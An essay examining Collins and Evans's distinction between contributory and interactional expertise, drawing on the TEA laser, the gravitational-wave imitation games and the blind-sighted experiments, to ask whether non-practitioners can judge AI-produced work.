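# Contributory and interactional expertise in judging AI-produced work

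## Two kinds of expertise and four kinds of judge

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work to its practitioners' standard. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's spoken language, gained through long immersion among its practitioners, whether or not one can do the work oneself. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, both then at Cardiff University, introduced the terms in 2002, and by 2015 other scholars had cited the works behind them more than 2,300 times. The distinction appeals because much expert work goes for approval to people who could not have produced it. Managers choose between engineering designs, referees assess kinds of experiments they have never run, and committees decide which research to fund. Can someone who speaks a field's language but does not do its work tell good work from bad?

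The question arises largely because practitioners do not write down everything they know, and probably could not write down some of it if they tried. Even a diligent judge therefore cannot learn all of it by reading.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know and use but have not put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines it for laboratory science as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

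His best-known example, from the start of his career, is the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, and it ran at gas pressures that nobody else had managed. Somebody who had already built one could put together the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited a place that already had one, telephoned it repeatedly, or taken on someone who had worked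 there.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes one reason why builders who worked from a circuit diagram couldn't get their laser to fire. The diagram shows a line joining a capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the real lead should be. Because the capacitor is big and heavy, the builders put it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. That lead was too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to fire. People who had seen a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

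Their hosts often could not have explained the frame. The laboratories that had mastered the laser did not understand it well enough to list what mattered, and sometimes they stressed details that did not matter. One of them handed out equations for the exact profile of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

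Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that the wire is a poor example of tacit *knowledge*. If visitors copied a short lead along with everything else, and nobody was attending to its length, then they were just copying and nobody knew anything about the lead. Collins's later summary of the case is open to this objection, since he describes scientists who built in short leads without knowing why. The dispute makes little difference to judging, because either way the documents left out a feature the laser needed. A judge who had only the documents would have approved a laser that could not work, and might well have rejected the banister rail.

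Collins distinguishes several reasons why such things go unsaid. Experts may hide the tricks of the trade, or a journal may have no room for them. An expert and a newcomer may attend to different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the newcomer doesn't think to ask about it. Some things can only be pointed at or felt. Some habits matter without anyone having noticed, and the short lead seems to be one of these. People also have abilities they use without knowing how, such as forming an acceptable sentence in their native language. Over time, research reduces how much goes unsaid. Once physicists understood the effect of the lead, they could pass it on in one sentence.

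### What the two expertises are, and where the terms came from

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the distinction between talk and practice to arguments about artificial intelligence in the mid-1990s, before the terms "contributory" and "interactional expertise" existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a computer could not be intelligent without a human-like body. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent in speech. Collins agreed with Lenat on this point. He argued that a community needs to sit on chairs to have a language about chairs, but one member can learn that language from the others without ever sitting. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks's account is shaky evidence, since he was writing for another purpose.

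The term "interactional expertise" came out of Collins's fieldwork with physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space sent out by violent events among the stars. He had been studying these physicists since 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to most of their conferences. By the end of the 1990s he found that he could talk technically with them about their physics, although he had never built any apparatus, done any of the calculations or helped to write a paper. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins maintained that Barish's team did not yet know enough about noise in their 40-metre prototype to build the big machines with confidence. He used the term for what let him hold such a conversation.

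Collins and Evans (2002) put the term "interactional expertise" into print in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, an article about who should have a say in technical decisions that affect the public. They based the idea on their own work as sociologists of science. A sociologist begins studying a science with no expertise in it and, with effort, may reach interactional expertise, "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". Few go on to contributory expertise, "enough expertise to contribute to the science of the field being analysed". Neither kind depends on formal qualifications. The article's main example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose hills were contaminated by radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved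 on those hills, and on some points they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen.

To "interact interestingly" is a rather low standard, and Collins soon raised it. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) defines interactional expertise as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. Collins and Evans set out the full scheme in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). According to the review in American Scientist (2008), contributory expertise in the book means having enough skill and tacit knowledge to take a full part in an activity, and the model case is the ability to do experiments in a specialised science. Interactional experts, according to Physics World's review, *Spot the physicist*, share some of that tacit knowledge and are fluent in the language of the specialism but not in its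 practice. The book also contains the strong interactional hypothesis, a deliberately bold conjecture that no test using language alone could tell the best interactional experts from practitioners. Collins and Evans have since complained about "interactional expertise lite", the loose use of the term to license anyone's opinion in a technical debate.

The strictness matters because this fluency does not come from reading. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, recount an earlier survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor, who argued that the standard design of detector could not work. One of the physicists granted that the paper was professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations. They still chose not to study it, because they had never heard of the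 journal or the author, the style was wrong in ways that are hard to specify, and they recognised a familiar kind of cranky attack on relativity. An outsider would have had none of this to go on, even after reading every page with care. The survey shows how insiders sort papers quickly, without working through the argument, but not how often they sort them wrongly.

Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by listening to cyclists. But Collins (2018) claims in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* that a non-rider who had spent long enough among cyclists could say everything there is to say about riding as well as a cyclist could. He calls this "walking the talk". It depends on what he calls a practice language, the way of talking that develops around a practice and carries much of its tacit knowledge.

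In 2002 Collins and Evans thought it might be possible to do the work of a field without being able to talk about it. The Cumbrian farmers could have contributed to the science of contaminated pasture without being able to hold their own in a conversation among radiation scientists, so long as the scientists took the trouble to learn from them. That example concerns fluency in somebody else's field. Within a field, Collins (2016) argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, novices learn the craft largely through talk, so every contributory expert has to be an interactional expert too. He also argues that physicists on a project such as LIGO, who each master one or two narrow practices, can fit their work together only because they all speak the same practice language.

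After that change, Collins needed a new name for people like himself, and he chose "special interactional expert", meaning someone who has interactional expertise in a field but has never practised it. The line between the two kinds of expertise is still unclear. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit that they cannot say where talk stops and practice starts in literary criticism. Peer reviewers are also hard to place, because they class them as mainly interactional experts even though reviewers plainly contribute to the fields they review. They regard the problem as an irritation for philosophers, with no serious practical consequences. That seems fair, provided one asks what work each judge has actually done.

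### Four judges

Asking that question gives four cases, which differ in where the judge's knowledge came from and in whether anything keeps it fresh:

- The current practitioner does the kind of work under judgement, and so finds out regularly what goes wrong with it.
- The lapsed practitioner once did the work and has stopped, like a laboratory head who last ran an experiment fifteen years ago. Such a person has memories of practice and usually still talks to people who practise.
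- The special interactional expert has never done the work but has spent years among people who do, as Collins did among the physicists.
- The person who trains after everyone has stopped practising has records, textbooks and perhaps some elderly teachers, but has no practitioners to talk to.

A non-practising judge is anyone who judges work in a field without currently doing it, whether they used to do it or never did. In the Cardiff scheme, meta-expertise is skill in judging experts or their work. Referred expertise is expertise from one field applied to judging or running work in another.

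The same person can be more than one of these kinds of judge, depending on the subject. A physicist who designs the suspensions for LIGO's mirrors is a current practitioner when reviewing a suspension design, but may know data analysis only from years of meetings and conversations. Collins says that reviewers have rarely done the particular work they are judging, and that the committees he watched at the US National Science Foundation did no experiments or calculations and only talked. If he is right, much of the judging inside healthy fields already rests on interactional expertise, though that does not show that the judging is good.

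The fourth case differs in kind from the third. People acquire interactional expertise from practitioners, and Collins and Evans suggest that keeping it also requires contact with practitioners. Without that contact, a speaker's practice language would wither or become distorted, though they present this as an idea that still needs testing. On their account, someone who trains after the last practitioner has gone cannot become an interactional expert in the full sense, however well he or she has learned the vocabulary.

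The case from which Collins drew his definition of tacit knowledge shows how much can depend on living practitioners. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how long it keeps ringing after a blow. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, and for some twenty years no Western laboratory could repeat the result. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still failed. It succeeded in June 1999, when the same Russian returned to Glasgow for another week. After that, a member of the Glasgow team who had worked beside him could repeat it in California with no Russian present. If the Moscow group had disbanded in 1990, other physicists might have rediscovered the method, but they could not have learned it from the published papers.

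### Outcome checks and open-ended work

These distinctions matter little when anyone can see whether the work succeeded. A working TEA laser emits an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, and Collins, a sociology student, could see that as well as any physicist could. This kind of test is an outcome check, which requires no understanding of how the thing was made. The smoke shows only that the laser fires, not why it fires or whether another design would be better. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked, and that they contradicted each other.

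In 1972 Collins drove around North America, partly to make the same kind of study of gravitational-wave detectors, but on the way home he realised that he could not do it. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had claimed to detect the waves, and others disputed the claim. Nobody could say whether a good detector should register waves or nothing, so nobody could show that a detector worked. Repeating the experiment did not help, because the scientists disagreed about which repetitions were competent. Collins told Physics Today that Weber's critics had to get others to agree that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. Work is open-ended in this sense when no outcome check exists at the time of judging, so somebody has to assess its quality.

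The definition includes the time of judgement because a check may become available later. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian sapphire results were genuine, nearly a year before they obtained such a result themselves. They based this on how carefully the Russians worked and how often their visitor's small adjustments improved the readings. The measurement of June 1999 proved them right. The case is encouraging, but the judges were experimenters who had spent months struggling with the same apparatus, so it is evidence about people close to the practice. It does not show whether a special interactional expert would have seen what they saw.

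These distinctions are pressing now because AI produces work that until recently only practitioners could produce. For now, people who do the same work, or did it recently, can judge it. But practitioners who hand their work over to AI become lapsed practitioners, and if beginners stop learning by doing, a field will eventually have only judges who trained after the practice ended. Outcome checks can partly replace expert judgment. A computer-checked proof is valid whatever wrote it, and nobody has to follow the steps to know that. But a research plan, or an explanation of why a project is failing, has no such check when somebody has to accept or reject it.

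## Passing as an expert in conversation: the imitation game experiments

Collins and Evans wanted to know how much expertise someone can gain from talk alone, without ever doing a field's work. Their most extreme answer is the strong interactional hypothesis. As Collins states it, no test "involving linguistic discourse alone" could tell a contributory expert from a person with as much interactional expertise as anyone can acquire. This is a best case, in which the person has had every chance to absorb the field's talk.

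Collins gives the example of a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth. After enough intensive conversation with tennis players, this person could in principle understand tennis as well as someone who had played it for a lifetime. Collins has since suggested limiting the claim to people who have been unable to practise since early in life, because some conditions present from birth may affect how the brain develops in infancy.

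Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture, Karl Popper's phrase. They accept that it may be false and value it for the experiments it provokes. But Popper wanted conjectures that an experiment could refute, and this one is hard to refute. A defender can blame a failed test on too little immersion, and a sceptic can attribute a passed test to some practice picked up along the way. Collins and Evans admit both difficulties. A clean test needs people who have had full access to the talk but none to the practice, and such people are rare.

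Collins (2020) further argues in *Interactional Imogen* that a practice language carries enough understanding for a fluent speaker to make practical judgements as good as those of contributory experts, and that this is how technical managers can run projects whose work they do not do. This claim matters more for judging than the hypothesis does, and it could be false even if the hypothesis is true, since someone might talk faultlessly about a field and still misjudge a new piece of work in it.

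### The argument with Barish

Collins's argument with Barry Barish in 2000 is an example of this fluency. LIGO's detectors are interferometers, which send laser light down two long arms and compare the returning beams to see whether either arm has changed length. Noise is anything else that disturbs the reading. Collins pressed Barish on the doubts that Bob Spero, the disaffected LIGO scientist, had about scaling up from the 40-metre prototype to four-kilometre arms.

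Barish had a strong reply. The prototype could already measure movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, and he said that LIGO needed nothing finer. A gravitational wave changes the length of an arm by a fixed fraction, so LIGO's arms, a hundred times as long as the prototype's, would change by a hundred times as much, which would supply the rest of the sensitivity. He said that unexplained noise might amount to a factor of two, but nothing like a factor of twenty, and he called the remaining work engineering.

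At this point in the annotated transcript, Collins invites readers to work out what he said next. He tells them that if they cannot, they have less interactional expertise than he had, however well they think they have followed his explanations of the physics.

Collins asked Barish whether the prototype had used power recycling, which sends light that would otherwise leave the interferometer back into it, so that more light circulates. Barish said no. Collins asked why LIGO would need it if length alone was enough. Barish explained that the longer arms needed more light to reach the limit set by shot noise, the unevenness caused by light arriving as separate photons. LIGO would therefore differ from the prototype in configuration as well as length, and the prototype had not fully explored that configuration. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. "Of course,"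 Barish said. Collins then asked whether power recycling could bring in noise that Barish's curve did not show. Barish said it could, but that this would be "technical" noise, which was boring and took hard work to remove, rather than fundamental noise. Collins answered that Robbie Vogt, LIGO's previous director, had reported unexpected noise whenever the configuration changed.

Barish's argument depended on length being the only relevant difference between the two machines, and Collins found another without doing any calculation. He had to know how the prototype had run, how LIGO would run, and that changing the arrangement could matter, which makes the exchange closer to technical criticism than to chat. But he had Spero's position to argue from, the example is a single conversation that he selected and annotated himself, and Barish never accepted the conclusion. Collins was less successful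 when he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself. This led to another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

### How the game works

In the imitation game, an old parlour game, a judge sends written questions to a hidden man and woman, one of whom pretends to be the other sex, and tries to tell who is pretending. Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on the game, replacing the pretender with a computer. Collins ran games with human players in the late 1980s, trying without success to show that women were better than men at catching men who posed as women. From 2004 he and Evans used the game to test for interactional expertise.

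In their version, the judge and one of two hidden players belong to the group whose expertise is in question, and the other player pretends to belong. Judges make up their own questions, usually six to eight, then say who they think is pretending, how confident they are and why. Their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *The imitation game*, the journalist Matthew Reisz (2017) recalls judging a game in Cardiff between a man and a woman posing as a man, and confidently giving the wrong answer.

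Collins and Evans compare two conditions, each named for its expected result. In the "identify" condition, the pretender comes from a group that has had little contact with the judge's group, so the judge should be able to identify the pretender. In the "chance" condition, the pretender has lived among the judge's group and heard its members talk for years, so the judge should do no better than chance. For example, a sighted person posing as blind before a blind judge is in the identify condition, and a blind person posing as sighted before a sighted judge is in the chance condition.

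The comparison is necessary because a pretender can pass when the questions are dull or the judge is careless. If judges catch the pretenders in one condition and miss them in the other, the game can at least sometimes expose pretenders. The control is still imperfect because the two conditions use different judges, and one group may be better at thinking of revealing questions.

### Collins among the physicists

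In the best-known game, Collins tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. One physicist from that field asked seven questions by email, and Collins and another physicist from the field answered them. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not decide which was his, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

Other accounts from the time give different figures. Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, repeats Slate magazine's report that seven of the nine chose Collins, and Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, adds that one chose the physicist and one could not decide. Collins ran the test and has given the same figures in several publications, so his count is the better one to use, though the panel failed to pick out its colleague on either count.

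One of the questions Rivelles lists asked whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another asked whether a radio wave could have the same effect on an interferometer as a gravitational wave if the end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges. Nobody could answer the second question from a newspaper article, but neither needs a calculation, and the rules banned mathematical questions. Orzel, a physicist, therefore found the result unsurprising, since good science writers without science degrees explain physics in words all the time. He also reports that the judges found the real physicist's answers heavy with jargon, as if the writer were trying too hard to impress them.

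Collins and Evans say they also excluded personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The organisers edited the dialogues to remove obvious marks of style, and the judges had to focus on the substance of the answers. These measures make sense if the aim is to isolate technical understanding, although Orzel's point about jargon suggests that style got through anyway.

The ban on mathematics is harder to defend. According to Physics World, Collins and Evans argue that physicists do no mathematics when they talk in meetings, referee papers or assess grant proposals. The magazine's reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to the work. Both claims can be true, but the physicist's is more relevant to judging, because submitted work often contains calculations, and a referee who cannot follow them has to take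 them on trust.

The first game also had no control. Nobody without Collins's years of immersion answered the seven questions, so there is no evidence that the questions would have exposed such a person. Only two judges made a choice, and two judges guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time.

Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a second game, from 2015, that dealt with part of this. He suspected that his expertise had faded because he had attended only about one meeting a year for several years. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, including how ten times the laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies and what noise a detector avoids by going underground. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department,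 and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the 72 shuffled answers on a four-point scale, from "does not know" gravitational-wave physics up to "knows" it. The highest possible total for a set of eight answers was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by two physicists from other fields | Marked by two social scientists new to the subject |
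|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 18 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 18 | 19 |

When specialists marked the answers, Collins scored within two points of the specialists' own average and well ahead of everyone else. More surprisingly, the astronomers averaged 2.4 out of 4 per answer, a little above "unconvincing", and barely beat the social scientists, even though the best-scoring astronomer had attended gravitational-wave seminars for years and had read papers in the field for peer review and policy committees. Scientific training and occasional contact with the neighbouring field did not make the astronomers fluent. This supports the view that fluency takes long immersion, though the evidence comes from three astronomers and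 one sociologist, Collins, who designed the test.

### Colour, pitch and sight

Collins and Evans also tested colour-blind people, who grow up among people who see colours and talk about them. In Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins reports that judges could not distinguish the colour-blind participants from colour perceivers. They used perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, as the opposite case, because people who lack it do not usually spend their lives among people who have it. Collins does not say which group passed more successfully, but his theory predicts that the colour-blind would.

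The experiment with blind people gave the most striking results. Collins and Evans did not really believe the strong interactional hypothesis and wanted to find where it failed, so they chose people who had been blind from a very early age. To their surprise, blind players passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, while sighted players passed as blind 13 per cent of the time. But the groups were small, and some participants played more than one role, so answering questions could teach them what to ask later as judges. Collins and Evans have since run much larger experiments, with about 200 games at a time, on subjects such as religion and sexuality. They stress that group pass rates do not show what a particular individual can do.

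American Scientist calls these experiments "rather strange" because they treat normal perception, such as seeing colours, as contributory expertise. The objection has some merit here, since seeing is not a trade with a standard of good work, and nobody needs a colour-blind person to approve a sighted person's perceptions. Blind adults have also talked with sighted people daily for decades, far more than managers or research funders talk with the specialists whose work they judge.

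### The street-crossing experiment

The psychologists Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison between blind and sighted people with more judges and better statistics in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to describe what they would do and notice. Each person did this twice, once truthfully and once posing as a member of the other group, producing 32 descriptions. Judges decided whether each description was genuine, taking them one at a time, and could not ask questions. There were 46 blind judges, 136 sighted judges who had little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get about and had 13 years' experience on average.

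Arsal and colleagues measured performance with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. This was a sensible precaution, because the judges leaned towards calling descriptions genuine. The measure of ability is sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of pretended ones that the judge accepts. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. A judge who accepts 70 per cent of the genuine descriptions and 30 per cent of the pretended ones has a d′ of about 1.05.

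In the identify condition, with descriptions from blind people and from sighted people posing as blind, the blind judges scored 0.937, the specialists 0.678 and the other sighted judges 0.441. An unbiased judge with those scores would be right about 68, 63 and 59 per cent of the time, so even the blind judges made many mistakes. The blind judges' lead over the other sighted judges was statistically significant, but the specialists' lead was not (p = 0.076).

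Arsal and colleagues conclude that the specialists' insight into blind people's knowledge appears no better than that of other sighted people. That is a little too strong, because the specialists' score lies between the other two and 39 people may be too few to establish a modest advantage. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that years of professional contact teach specialists to recognize blind speakers as well as blind people do. The result is also limited because Arsal and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the specialists had much more social contact with blind people, and because they asked the specialists only whether a speaker was blind. At work, specialists presumably have to judge whether a blind person's way of crossing a road is safe.

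The result in the chance condition contradicted the Cardiff result. Sighted judges had a sensitivity of 0.668 in detecting blind people who posed as sighted, and the specialists had a sensitivity of 0.398. Only the blind judges, at 0.244, did no better than chance. Seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth, so the result fits Hubert Dreyfus's view that people cannot fully understand an activity they have never been able to carry out. It also fits the milder reading that conversation with sighted people rarely covers what a person looks at while crossing a road.

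Other features of the design make the numbers hard to interpret. Blind speakers' genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and sighted speakers' imitations 184, so a judge who knew nothing about blindness could have scored above chance by picking the longer ones as genuine. Blind speakers always gave their genuine account first and sighted speakers gave theirs second. Judges also could not ask follow-up questions, which Collins relied on with Barish.

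### Passing and finding fault

Of these experiments, the marking in the 2015 game comes closest to testing whether a non-practising judge can assess an answer. Collins did well at one part of it, separating the gravitational-wave physicists from the astronomers, which his marks did even more sharply than the physicists' own. He was marking four months after writing his own answers and recognised only two of them. The two physicists from other fields, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, gave much more even marks. This is weak evidence against the view of Physics World's reviewer, who would rather have a physicist from another field referee a gravitational-wave paper than a sociologist who had passed the game. It is weak because the two physicists disagreed with each other, and because short answers without mathematics give physicists little chance to use their training.

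Collins did badly where he thought the physicists were wrong. The question about going underground depended on gravity gradients, small changes in the pull on a detector's mirrors as mass moves about nearby. He believed the main cause was wind changing the density of the air, which a shallow tunnel would deal with. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that wind had little effect. They had come to see tiny ripples in the ground as the serious problem, and a detector would have to go much deeper to escape those. Collins had missed the change, so he marked the physicists down, and he learned only "after a lot of inquiries" that the mistake was his. He reckons that a short conversation would have brought him up to date, but at the time he had no reason to think he needed one.

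He caught no errors in the physicists' answers, but the game did not test whether he could. A player passes an imitation game by giving answers that members of the group would accept, and repeating the group's current beliefs is enough, even where they are mistaken. Someone who has to approve a design or a research plan, however, must look for faults in work that sounds right, because its author is usually fluent too. None of these experiments gave an interactional expert work with a known flaw to see whether he or she would find it.

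## Is interactional expertise a distinct kind of knowledge?

Someone who passes an imitation game evidently knows something, but the result does not show what kind of knowledge it is. Collins claims that fluency in a practice language is a distinct kind of knowledge, which lets people understand a practice that they cannot carry out. He distinguishes it from a large stock of facts, which a diligent reader could build up without meeting anyone, and from a weak version of the practitioner's own skill, which people who never practise would have little of. His critics dispute where this understanding comes from, how deep it goes and how to tell it from ordinary expertise.

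### The separation principle

Collins's argument starts with communities and draws on the philosopher Peter Winch's idea that a society's concepts and activities make sense only together. One of Winch's examples is the discovery of germs. Surgeons who said they believed in germs but kept operating in dirty, bloodstained waistcoats would have made nonsense of the concept, and surgeons' scrubbing before an operation would look like an empty ritual to anyone who had never heard of germs. Similarly, there could be no language of tennis if nobody played tennis.

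A community needs both language and practice to form its understanding of the world, but one member can acquire that understanding from the language alone. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. For example, most people who understand what a germ is have never scrubbed for surgery. They learned the concept by growing up among people who take hygiene for granted and talk accordingly.

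The name dates from 2015, but Collins had published the idea in 1996, in a review of a book by Hubert Dreyfus. Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's body, arguing that its knees do not bend as ours do and so it would have no concept of a chair. Collins replied that the bodies that matter are those of the lion's friends. A cub that could talk and grew up among people would, "in spite of its funny legs", learn to speak about chairs as they do.

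The argument also depends on Collins's claim that speaking is itself a practice. Children learn to talk much as they learn to walk, without knowing how they do it, and adults become fluent by practising among fluent speakers. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins adds that people pick up much of a field's practical understanding without noticing, from the way its words and silences go together. If that is right, talk passes on tacit knowledge as well as facts, and someone who has talked with players for long enough, such as his tennis enthusiast in a wheelchair, can understand tennis. The enthusiast still cannot play; Collins and Evans mean only the kind of understanding that shows up in conversation.

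The examples show that people understand a good deal about practices they have never taken up, but they show less about how good that understanding is. Recognising a chair is easier than foreseeing that a new design will hurt the sitter's back. Most people know why surgeons scrub, but few could watch a surgeon do it and say whether it was done well enough. Judging work requires this more demanding kind of understanding, and the chair and germ examples give no reason to think that talk alone provides it.

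Collins's evidence from demanding fields is mainly the division of labour in projects such as LIGO, where specialists know most of one another's work only through talk. He infers that a special interactional expert may differ from any one of the specialists by only a single practical skill. He asks why an outsider could not follow the talk that specialists use to coordinate their work. One answer is that the specialists have practical skills of their own, which may help them understand one another. A physicist who builds lasers has presumably dealt with noise and unreliable equipment, and may draw on this when a colleague talks about mirror suspensions. Coordination also does not always require shared fluency. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, defend Collins and Evans but point out that Collins and Evans themselves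 accept other ways for expert communities to collaborate. Two groups can, for instance, use a simplified language between them or work on a common object that each understands in its own way.

Collins also admits that immersion can fail. He once tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors by immersing himself in the field's talk, but could not. Some practices may have no honest talk to learn from. He suggests that front-line war is one, because soldiers seem reluctant to describe the worst of it to people who were not there, and much public language about war is jingoistic. So a special interactional expert can learn only what practitioners are willing and able to say to one another.

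### Madeleine's body

Collins's main example of someone who had the language without the practices is Madeleine, a blind woman whom Oliver Sacks described as severely disabled from birth but fully fluent. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that she still had a good deal of bodily experience. She had a front and a back, for example, and could feel which was which. She could also extrapolate from what she had felt to what she had not.

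Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argue that Collins misunderstands embodiment and that his sociological perspective makes the mistake worse. According to Collins (2004), in *The trouble with Madeleine*, they accuse him of treating the body as no more than the sum of its parts. On that view, a woman who cannot see or use her limbs has less of a body than other people. Selinger and Mix think a body works as a whole, so someone who has lost the use of several parts may still have what she needs to learn a language.

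In the four-part exchange *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins accepted that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he said that the body Selinger's argument required was "still a vestigial thing", and that the useful question was how the ability to join a community's talk changes as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus thought that both had a point, but that Collins still underrated the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

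By 2020 Collins had revised his position further, and he now distinguishes three senses of "body". The individual body is a particular person's body, with its own abilities. The species body is the kind of body a species has evolved, along with its brain and speech organs. The generalised body is the basic senses that people share with many animals, including a sense of up and down, movement and gravity.

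Collins revised his view of the lion cub after a thought experiment about aliens, though he saw in retrospect that cats and dogs illustrate the same point. They grow up in human homes, like babies, but never learn to talk, and researchers who brought up chimpanzees to communicate with people had very limited success. An animal evidently needs the right kind of brain as well as the right company. Madeleine had inherited a human brain, which evolved in creatures with human bodies, and a computer has no such inheritance, so Collins now calls his earlier agreement with Lenat "over-hasty". He leaves open whether engineers could build a substitute, and whether it would also need a generalised body.

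These concessions matter for the argument about computers, but they hardly affect a comparison between human judges. Every manager, referee and sociologist has a human brain and a generalised body, so these can't explain why one of them understands a field better than another. Collins makes the same point about sports coaches. Dreyfus's stronger view, that people must do an activity to understand it fully, remains in dispute. Collins reports that this view drove Dreyfus to say that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. That report may be unfair to Dreyfus, since Selinger accused Collins in 2008 of getting Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence wrong. Whether or not Dreyfus held it, the claim seems too strong as a general one about coaches.

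Collins also objects to the idea that people understand other practices by extrapolating from their own. If practising one thing let people understand any other, he argues, nobody would need to specialise, and a swimmer could coach tennis. The idea explains nothing until somebody says how far extrapolation reaches. That demand is reasonable, but Collins has the same difficulty saying how much people can learn through talk. His conditions include enough ability and perseverance, but nobody could use them to predict that he would fail with semiconductors and succeed with gravitational waves.

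Extrapolating from related experience could also help people learn from talk. Someone who has never held a racket may get more out of tennis talk if they have thrown a ball and missed. If so, a judge with experience of neighbouring work should learn a field's language faster than one without it. Such experience cannot replace learning the language, though, since Collins outscored the astronomers in the 2015 game despite their experience of neighbouring work.

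### Does seeing and doing deepen understanding?

A more practical challenge came from Rodrigo Ribeiro, who wrote his doctorate under Collins and Evans in Cardiff and published with them. He then spent a year at Berkeley with Dreyfus. In *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise*, Ribeiro (2013) links how people are immersed in a practice to what they learn from it, with the design of training programmes in mind. His framework has three main classes. In linguistic socialisation, a person only talks with practitioners. In physical contiguity, they also see the work being done, and in physical immersion, they do it themselves.

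Ribeiro and Lima used the framework to argue against interactional expertise in *The value of practice* (2016). In a passage that Collins and Evans quote, they hold that the type of immersion people have in a practice "defines their abilities and understanding" of it. They call interactional expertise gained by talk alone "pure" and object that there is "not a single example" of it. Collins is not an example, since he visited the detectors whose physicists he studied, and in their view Madeleine is not one either. People fed, washed and carried her, and she was a daughter and a friend who could complain about a bad day or thank somebody for their kindness. She learned to do things with words because she took part in the life the words belonged to.

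Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that Ribeiro and Lima confuse what is efficient with what is necessary. Trainees found a visit to their future workplace helpful, and translators felt they learned a field's language better near the work. This shows that seeing the work helps, but not that longer and more intensive conversation would have failed. Collins and Evans also argue that if Madeleine was, as Ribeiro and Lima describe her, a full social being with opinions about other people's lives, then she understood things that her body had never let her experience, and she must have learned them from conversation.

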